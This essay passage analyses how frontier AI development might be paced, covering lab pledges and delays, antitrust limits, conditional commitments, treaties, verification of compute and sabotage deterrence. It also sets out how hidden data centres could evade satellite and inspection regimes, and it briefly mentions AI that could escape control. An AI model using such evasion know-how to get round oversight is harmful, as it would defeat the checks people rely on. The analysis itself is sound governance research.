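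OpenAI's promise is a small piece of evidence against premise 2, the claim that a rival's pace does not depend on ours. Anthropic made the promise first, by itself, and OpenAI, its main competitor, followed within days. However, letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and neither lab has fully kept the promise. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the labs have let evaluators in but withheld some of what an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

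A joint accord signed with President Trump on 29 September committed companies to even less. The leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify safety, submit to an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* observes that the labs were already doing these things, and that the accord has no deadlines or penalties and uses the word "should" throughout. Each company could sign without trusting the others because none had to give anything up.

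### The November essay and the six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he no longer thought voluntary action would be enough, and he outlined a law for all frontier developers.

Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block dangerous ones. The law would also require embedded evaluators and bar developers from exceeding certain levels of capability until their safety and security had improved to match.

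The most novel proposal is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop later ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. A company that produced such a model every six months would be unable to use its newest one for this research between a third and half of the time, though it could presumably keep using the previous model. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days, or about 8% of the time on the same schedule. Comparing 14 days with 60 gives a fair indication of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone.

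Amodei's plan would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. Some critics found the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, said that slowing down was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In thezvi's view, a company could easily game the required risk reports if it wanted to.

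Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Anthropic would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. If Anthropic led its nearest American competitor by three months, six weeks would be almost half of that lead. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most, and six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of that.

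The actual loss of time is probably smaller. Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that outsiders have only the company's word for the original date. But it accepts that a delay took place, because a false statement to investors would be a legal risk.

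Anthropic's longer delay earlier in the year is better evidence that a leading lab can hold back alone. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. The company still remained at the frontier. Its shares rose almost 16% on the day the six-week delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused.

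A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common rules that would set flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. They did not propose a matching delay.

Amodei calls his theory of why restraint spreads a "race to the top". When a safety practice helps attract new employees to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, competition for staff rewards some kinds of caution. But Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. His anecdotes about recruitment can't show whether the spread of safety practices outweighs that acceleration.

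### Whether two leaders could simply stop

David Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered the September essay with "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and capability, and that they had said themselves that their lead was widening. He said they should slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If they didn't slow down, people would know that their call for regulation was just an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

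Sacks is right that neither company needs permission to slow down alone, as both have shown this year. He also makes a good point that a company whose AI enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits, and that customers don't want agents that behave unpredictably. Some safety work therefore pays for itself, and a company that neglects that work can't blame its competitors. Amodei replies that liability is necessary but not sufficient. It does little about disasters too large for the company to pay for.

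Even if both leaders did exactly what Sacks suggested, the total delay couldn't exceed their lead over the next company, however they spread out the slowdown. Suppose a third company is three months behind and doesn't change its pace. If the leaders stop completely, it catches up after three months. If they continue at half speed, it catches up after six months, during which the frontier advances by three months' worth of progress instead of six. In both cases the frontier is delayed by three months, and after that the third company determines how fast it advances.

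That is well short of the year or two Amodei wants. Even if every American company joined in, the same calculation would give only 6 to 12 months, which is his estimate of their lead over China. This may be why he combines pacing with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would make Chinese labs take longer to catch up.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, uses Roussel and colleagues' model to criticize that combination. It places Amodei's plan in the region they call "Subversion", where the leader pauses while the laggard sprints, and argues that the laggard stops only when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. That is a fair warning about China's motives, but in that region the leader still does better by pausing, and fewer chips would make the laggard less likely to overtake during the pause.

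The delay could be longer for two reasons. First, the leaders may be moving faster than the companies behind them. If the third company trails by three months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, and is still moving at the pace of a year ago, it will need almost six months to close the gap. Second, it might slow down once it had caught up. Musk and Hassabis have both backed pacing, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that alignment could become "the gating factor" as Meta approached the frontier, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader with a small lead needed only a 17% chance of being joined to justify slowing down. Still, Musk's three words of support are not a commitment, and the company in third place would obviously be tempted to praise restraint and then use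 the leaders' restraint to overtake them.

Sacks' position has the same weakness as Johnson's and Bessent's. A voluntary slowdown would use up the American lead over China just as a law would, and he has said that every month of that lead counts. He writes in his post that China is unlikely to join a global agreement and that this "has to be taken into account", but he doesn't explain how the two companies should do so.

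### What antitrust law allows

Sacks told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence and, in the same post, to stop pretending they needed antitrust relief to "form a cartel". Such an agreement carries more antitrust risk the closer the companies are to the duopoly he described.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it, but they condemn a few kinds almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. A promise between two dominant companies not to build better models looks like an agreement to limit output.

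An agreement between AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that defended a slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could reply that a catastrophe would harm people who never bought their products, but no court has ruled on an agreement of this kind.

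There are good reasons for antitrust law to discourage competitors from agreeing to slow research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial and accepted a ban on such agreements. If AI companies had an exemption for any agreement on the pace of research, it could protect a similar pact to delay safety technology.

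Companies can still do a lot without an antitrust exemption. Either company can slow down alone, and the other can see this and follow, because similar behavior without an agreement is not a violation. In principle, that is enough for the kind of mutual pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Companies can also usually set common safety standards, and they can lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since 1961. An open offer to slow down if a named competitor does the same is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, after an executive used a public call with investors to signal the terms on which the company would stop undercutting its only major rival.

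Amodei wrote that *some* useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and he urged companies to start setting standards together in the meantime. Lawyers at these companies have particular reason to be cautious now. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the labs' safety campaign an attempt to shut out competitors, and on 30 September the agency disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies contain their agents and disclose incidents.

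If the administration wants the leading companies to agree among themselves, as Sacks says, it could make that easier by having the Justice Department tell them in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular agreement. State governments and private companies could still sue, and private plaintiffs could claim triple damages, so full protection would require an act of Congress. Even then, a company that refused to sign would not have to slow down.

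## Agreements and laws that would bind all sides

A national law could bind companies that a private pact would not, and a treaty might bind countries. Premise 5 of the rival-conduct argument, that no arrangement can bind both sides, is false for companies in the same country. It is much closer to the truth for the United States and China, mainly because neither can yet check what the other's data centers are computing.

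### One law for every company in a country

If only one lab runs a month-long safety test, it falls a month behind its competitors. A law requiring every lab to run the test would remove that disadvantage. A company that says it would be more careful if its competitors were too is therefore arguing only against acting alone, and it has given a reason for a national law.

Some lawmakers have started working on laws that would bind competing labs. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, even if the model was only used internally. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes that bill and proposes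 that no AI policy should systematically disadvantage the more cautious labs. A rule that covers every lab meets that standard more easily than a voluntary pledge.

A government can also enforce such a law with tools that already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists records from cloud providers, identity checks on their customers and software that classifies what customers are running. These tools are good enough for licensing and reporting rules at home, where the government can also search offices and fine or prosecute people who lie, but not for a treaty between rivals, since neither can prosecute the other.

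A national law can leave some competitors uncovered. The Center for American Progress says that the Trump administration's testing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, although the government used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks. American companies can fairly complain about this difference. Congress could close much of the gap by applying the same tests to any model that American cloud companies host, wherever its developer is based. But no American law covers models that a lab in Hangzhou trains in China, so the two governments need an arrangement to cover them.

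### Promises with a condition attached

The simplest arrangement is a *conditional commitment*, a promise to hold back if named others do so too. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose A binds itself to do whatever B does. B can no longer get 4, because A will never hold back alone. B now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by continuing, so it holds back.

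But B has to believe the promise. Once B has held back, A gets 4 by breaking its word and only 3 by keeping it, so A needs something outside the game, such as a treaty with penalties, to hold it to the promise. In the assurance game, A gets 5 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so it only has to convince B that those are its preferences.

Two governments that each promise to restrict AI development if the other does can also end up waiting for each other. Both can keep racing without breaking their promises until they agree on a start date and a way to check compliance.

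Washington and Beijing have each hinted at conditions. The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent rejected a pause because, he said, China would not join. This could mean that he would accept a pause if China joined, or that he would reject one regardless. In late August, China's state broadcaster published two conditions for talks: that the two sides first separate real security threats from commercial competition, and that the United States show that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the Americans have mostly met the second condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI and the Illinois law. That seems generous, since the Illinois audits are more than a year away and the federal framework is still secret. Neither government has said what it would stop doing if the other met its terms.

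### Treaties that wait for members

A treaty can solve the problem of who goes first by taking effect only when enough countries have joined. Suppose five countries each decide whether to hold back from something dangerous. A country that holds back loses 5 points, but all five countries, including that one, gain 2 points each because the world is safer.

| Countries holding back | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
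|---|---|---|
| **1** | −3 | 2 |
| **2** | −1 | 4 |
| **3** | 1 | 6 |
| **4** | 3 | 8 |
| **5** | 5 | – |

No country will hold back alone. If the treaty takes effect once three countries have joined, signing it is safe, because a signatory has no obligations until then and gains afterwards. But membership stalls at three, since a fourth country would get a payoff of 3 by joining and 6 by staying out. The treaty could instead require all five countries to join before it takes effect, so that none could benefit from the others' restraint without joining. But the threat to abandon the treaty if one country refuses is weak, because the other four would each still gain 3 by going ahead, and the fifth knows this.

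Trade penalties are a better way to bring in the rest. If members threaten outsiders with a penalty of 4 points, the fourth country gets 3 points by joining and 2 by staying out, while the fifth gets 5 by joining and 4 by staying out. Both join, so the members never have to use the penalty.

The economist Scott Barrett explained the success of the Montreal Protocol in much this way in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The Protocol limited production of ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, and it came into force on 1 January 1989. Members then had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products containing them. A country that stayed out therefore lost most of its export market. To encourage poorer countries to join, the treaty gave them ten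 extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had done so.

The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence on how to get two rivals to start restricting themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that controls on CFCs would cost the country about 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of more than a trillion, even if no other country acted. The United States, the biggest consumer of CFCs, therefore had good reason to go first. Few people in Washington think the country would similarly benefit from restricting frontier AI on its own.

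A pause in AI development needs fewer founding parties than most environmental treaties, which is an advantage because, as Gan notes, rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and there are few players. If only the United States and China are near the frontier, a treaty that requires both to join is credible, because neither would pause without the other.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that if only the United States and China paused, other countries would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, therefore starts with the two powers and draws in other countries by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries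 that refused to join could face sanctions.

Withholding advanced chips would be an unusually strong trade penalty. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory those chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the chips themselves. A coalition that included these companies' home countries could shut an outsider out of frontier AI almost completely. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China regardless of what China does about safety, so the controls give China no reason to join an agreement. To use the controls as the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions, the United States would have to offer to relax some of them if China accepted limits and inspections, and many in Congress want to tighten them.

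### Where the danger begins

Even with penalties, countries have to agree on how much restraint is enough. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg found that agreement depends heavily on whether countries know where the danger starts.

Suppose ten countries will each lose 30 points in a disaster unless they contribute a total of 100 units of effort, and each country gives up 1 point for every unit it contributes. If the other nine have contributed 90 units, the tenth will contribute the last 10, because giving up 10 points is better than losing 30. Each country wants to do its share if the others do theirs, as in an assurance game.

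The game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma if the disaster could start anywhere between 50 and 150, with every point equally likely. A country that supplies one more unit of effort then gives up 1 point and reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 points to it. No country makes the effort, and disaster is certain. If each had supplied 15 units, the total of 150 would have prevented the disaster, and each would have lost half as much as it does when disaster strikes.

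In this example, the countries can cooperate as long as the uncertain range is no wider than 30, say from 85 to 115. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster matters much less. If the loss is equally likely to be 20 or 40, the average is still 30 and the calculation doesn't change.

Laboratory experiments support this. Typically, each player can spend money from a personal fund to keep the group on the safe side of a threshold, and everyone loses heavily if the group fails. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg report that groups almost always avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they then tested for a dividing line like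 the one at 30 and found that behavior changed sharply around it.

Frontier AI looks like a case where uncertainty about the right limit would make cooperation difficult. Four proposed treaties would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, but their limits range from 10²⁴ (a one followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷, so even supporters of a treaty disagree by a factor of a thousand. They also can't say how likely each limit is to be right. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* finds that cooperation suffers most when players know neither the threshold nor the odds of each possible value.

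But players in that experiment did better when they signaled early a willingness to contribute. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people also cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Evidence that narrows the range of possible thresholds is worth more than evidence that the disaster would be terrible, since many officials already accept that it would be. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, argues for openly showing China what the United States has observed, starting with the attack on Hugging Face. Governments can also agree on their own limit and penalize anyone who exceeds it, as they did with CFCs. They then need to agree only on the rule and how to check compliance.

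### What inspectors can check

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of verifying compliance with an AI treaty into three jobs. Inspectors have to track new chips from the factory, find existing chips, and check that known chips are not being used to break the rules.

Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. They assess only the engineering, not whether governments and companies would allow the tracking.

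**Existing chips.** Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, can be reliably spotted by satellite because their cooling equipment is large. In one test, a classifier working from satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

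The table combines those findings with a rough calculation of how quickly a hidden facility could reach the lowest and highest proposed limits, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | Yes, unless the owner disguises it, which is difficult | 7 hours | 10 months |
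| **10,000** | Usually, unless the owner disguises it | 3 days | 8 years |
| **1,000** | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks | 80 years |
| **100** | No, it fits in a 12-meter container | 10 months | 800 years |

Scher and colleagues would ban groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. On the same assumption, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could not enforce this rule by satellite, so they would depend on sales records, informants and spies.

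Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data center and compare its electricity use with what those chips should draw, which would expose undeclared chips. It is much harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computations, but could after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a timeline of six to more than eight years for the most important monitoring features inside chips, because companies would need about four years after inventing them to get them into enough data centers.

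*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that inspectors could add sooner. Network taps would record the data passing between chips, and a small trusted cluster would rerun samples of the work to check the results against what the owner had declared. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to get around these devices until researchers make substantial progress. Protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well these measures would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

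Engineers have started to build some of the equipment for verifying a treaty. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is testing network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips, and that another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its devices and publish the results. Both projects work with racks of servers, while a treaty would have to cover millions of chips. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group with Chinese and Western members, judged in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

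A complete halt to frontier AI development would be easier to verify than a limit on its pace, because inspectors who can't tell what a data center is computing can still have its owner switch it off and confirm that it stays off. The moderate restrictions that would reduce the United States' lead the least are therefore some of the hardest to verify abroad, though they are also the ones for which it least needs a treaty.

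### Better algorithms make the limits leak

Limits on computing power weaken as researchers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four, by which time the facility would be too small for satellites to find.

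Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but that would only slow its loss of effectiveness, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances frontier AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) shows how difficult such a ban would be to police. About half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100 chips, and inspectors have no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

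Scher offers two reasons for some optimism. The first is that several of the most valuable ideas work differently at large scale, so researchers have to test them on many chips. The second is that most people obey the law. Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut the worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its pace, the tenfold fall that took two years in the example would take about 21 years.

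That figure is speculative and assumes that people still do the research. AI systems may soon do most of it, and a government could run many copies in secret without recruiting anyone who might talk. A treaty that relies on whistleblowers would therefore work better before that happens.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that treaties will hold without the threat of force. They argue that armies want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that each side would continue its work because it suspected the other of continuing in secret. They expect restraint to come from "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country would disable a rival's most dangerous projects rather than let it build an AI that could dominate other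 countries or escape control. Each would hold back because it knew its rivals would do the same.

The threat of sabotage lowers the expected payoff for continuing alone, and it does not require either side to trust the other or sign anything. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoff for continuing alone without that threat is 4, compared with 3 for joint restraint. If a disabled project is worth nothing, a country does better to hold back once the rival's sabotage has more than a 25% chance of success.

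Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures: spying, secretly corrupting a training run, open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and missiles. They think defense is impractical, since an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the threats from leading to war, they want governments to make clear what would provoke each measure and to build data centers far from cities.

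The proposal removes the need for trust, but governments would still need information about each other's projects. A government that threatens to sabotage dangerous projects has to find them and tell them apart from a data center that runs a chatbot, which is the same problem inspectors face. It also has to decide when a project has become dangerous, and the two sides may disagree widely about that. A mistake could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. In the role-playing games described earlier, several attacks on the leader involved military force.

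Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this and see the threat of sabotage as a way to get inspections. A country that expects an attack on any suspicious data center has good reason to let inspectors in. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed planes fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. The threat is most useful as a penalty for breaking an agreement, since without an agreement it gives both sides a motive to hide their work.

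### Cheating and time to respond

Sceptics have good evidence that cheating would be common and slow to be detected. The Soviet biological weapons program ran for about 17 years under a treaty that banned it. The United States has trouble tracking even its own companies' chips. In 2024 it began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) shows that the case was still open in November 2026.

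People who make this argument also point out that nuclear inspectors can measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by their warheads, but no comparable instrument shows whether an AI model is dangerous. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans "dangerous models", but a weaker one to a treaty that limits chips, electricity and the size of training runs, which inspectors can measure.

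Inspection also exposes secrets. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also make a country less secure. Harack and colleagues propose a data center, checked by both sides, that would test each side's records and report only whether that side broke the rules. Nobody has yet built such a data center that two rival powers trust.

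Advocates of a treaty can argue that it only needs to expose a violation before it becomes decisive, which is easier to defend than the claim that inspectors would catch everyone. The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze gave the Senate this standard in 1988, when he said that the United States had to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the Soviets its benefit. The Montreal Protocol met a similar test after factories in eastern China began secretly making a banned CFC in about 2012. Scientists noticed the extra gas in the air and reported it in 2018, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The response came in time despite the six-year delay because the ozone layer changes slowly.

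AI would allow far less time to respond to a violation, but negotiators can create some by setting the limit well below the frontier. A secret project with 1,000 chips could break a limit of 10²⁴ operations in four weeks, but the resulting model would have used only about a quarter of the training computation of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. The project would need much longer to build something decisive. A limit of 10²⁷ is much harder to break in secret, but it leaves a smaller margin, because a country could train legally up to the limit and then exceed it slightly. The margin also shrinks as algorithms improve, so this defense works for some years but not indefinitely.

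Detecting cheating is useful only if the other side can act on it. In Gan's main example, a pause can last at most about 19 months if a country that discovers cheating can restart its own program at once. If restarting takes one month, the limit falls to about 15 months, and if it takes two, to about 11. A country that pauses therefore has to keep its researchers and data centers ready, which costs money and may look to its rival like preparation for a breakout. If both sides do safety research during the pause, the limit rises from 19 months to about 25, because the research makes cooperation more valuable.

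The treaty also has to say how a member can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes the START treaty of 1991 as its closest model. START limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals for 15 years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. A country leaving the AI treaty would still have to comply during the notice period, so its rival could prepare to resume development on the same day. A government that planned to violate the treaty would not give notice, so stopping it would depend on the inspectors.

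## The moral claim that someone else would do it anyway

Laws and treaties that bind every developer may take years. Until then, each researcher, company and government has to decide what to do while rivals carry on. Besides making a strategic argument, many of them claim that they do nothing morally wrong by building a dangerous system, because someone else would build it anyway. Philosophers have argued about this excuse for half a century, mostly using weapons as the example.

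### Two scientists

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (cited here in the 2003 Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else would take the job. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid reasoned the same way.

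Glover worries that this argument would also excuse hired killers and police torturers, since someone else can always be found to do their work. Yet it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, because the consequences seem to be the same whether or not a particular person refuses.

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes a harder case. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain of his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to someone who doesn't share his objections and will probably pursue the research more eagerly. Unlike Glover's scientist, George can therefore argue that taking the job would slow the research.

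Under utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, George should obviously accept the job. Williams objects that this leaves out the special responsibility people have for their own actions, as opposed to other people's. An engineer with doubts about a frontier lab may be in George's position, and so may a company that expects a more careless competitor to take its place.

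### Contributions too small to notice

People often confuse George's excuse with the claim that their own part is too small to matter. Glover answers that claim with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. Later the bandits develop a conscience, so on the next raid each takes just one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch.

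By this reasoning, an engineer who does a thousandth of the work on a dangerous model can't treat that share as zero. But the story doesn't undermine the excuse of a scientist who expects to be replaced, because the villagers would gain nothing from one bandit's refusal if another were waiting to take the same beans.

Some harms happen only once enough people have contributed, so no single person's contribution seems to matter (Kagan 2011). Suppose a lab would cancel a project if 50 engineers refused to work on it. Only the 50th refusal would change anything, but an engineer who thinks they have a 2% chance of being the 50th would, on average, prevent 2% of the project's harm by refusing. That can be a strong reason to refuse if the project could kill millions. An engineer who knows that nobody else will refuse has no such reason.

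### The effect on other people

Glover thinks a better reply to the weapons scientist is to consider the decision's other consequences. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, while the other applicants may not care how useful their work is. A principled refusal may also make weapons work less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and that habit may spread to the rest of their life.

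These effects can grow. When people start selling a currency, its price falls, which leads others to sell. Glover calls such processes spirals, and thinks people often underestimate them because nobody can say where one will start.

Williams doubts that remote effects, such as George's influence on other chemists, would change the answer in his case. Few people would hear of his decision, and most chemists have probably already made up their minds about weapons research. Williams suspects that utilitarians bring in such effects to reach a respectable conclusion. Glover partly agrees, accepting that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job, but he thinks a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously.

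The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is weaker for the head of an AI company than for a junior engineer, because the head's choices are more likely to influence rivals. Within days of Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise, which an unknown employee's resignation would not have achieved. Secrecy can also keep a refusal from influencing others, as it did when Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project.

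### Fairness, complicity and integrity

Other replies try to show that taking part is wrong even if it changes nothing. One appeals to fairness: if eight people offer to push a car up a hill and six would be enough, a person who only pretends to push takes advantage of the rest. Glover replies that the shirker makes the others push harder, whereas someone who stays home in a safe election doesn't make voting harder for anyone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, points out that people who care about fairness can reject this reply because they think unfairness is bad even when it burdens nobody.

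In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky discusses an example in which 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop. Fairness seems to require everyone to contribute, but Nefsky argues that it can do so only if a single pint could play a significant part in relieving the thirst. Otherwise, it is unclear why anyone should have to give up their pint.

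Fairness is therefore a good argument against a lab that secretly races while its competitors keep to a pause, because the lab gains from their restraint and puts them at a disadvantage. The argument is poor when competitors have not slowed down, since the lab then has no shared effort to exploit.

Arguments from complicity have a similar problem. Nefsky discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz's view that people who intend to do their part in a joint project share responsibility for its results. If two friends have a picnic and one lays the blanket on a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks, the second may also owe the gardener an apology, even though fetching the drinks was not wrong. Kutz's account can explain why an engineer should answer for what a lab builds, but it takes a further argument to show that the engineer should have refused to help. The account also doesn't make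 rival labs responsible for what the others build, because they have no joint project.

Williams appeals to integrity, a person's ability to live by the commitments that make them who they are. Glover tests this with another of Williams's cases. Jim arrives in a small town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives. The captain offers to free the other 19 if Jim shoots one himself. Glover thinks that a man who let 19 people die to avoid killing anyone himself would care too much about his own virtue. We might still admire the horror of killing that made him refuse, but Glover warns that admiring people's character does not make their decisions right.

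Jim would at least save 19 lives by shooting one captive. James Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* recounts a version by the philosopher Victor Tadros with only one captive, where Jim's reward for killing him is some jelly beans that would otherwise go to waste. The captive dies either way, but it still seems plainly wrong for Jim to shoot him. This is the best evidence that an act can be wrong even if someone else would otherwise do it.

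This verdict can't be applied to AI companies without further argument, because Jim has to kill the captive to get his reward, whereas a company can profit without any disaster. Christensen makes the same distinction for arms exporters, whose plans succeed as soon as the customer pays. Someone who knowingly imposes a risk still needs a justification, but the comparison with murder doesn't settle whether they have one.

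### What an offer to sell adds

Governments openly defend arms exports with the excuse that another country would supply the buyer anyway. In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States.

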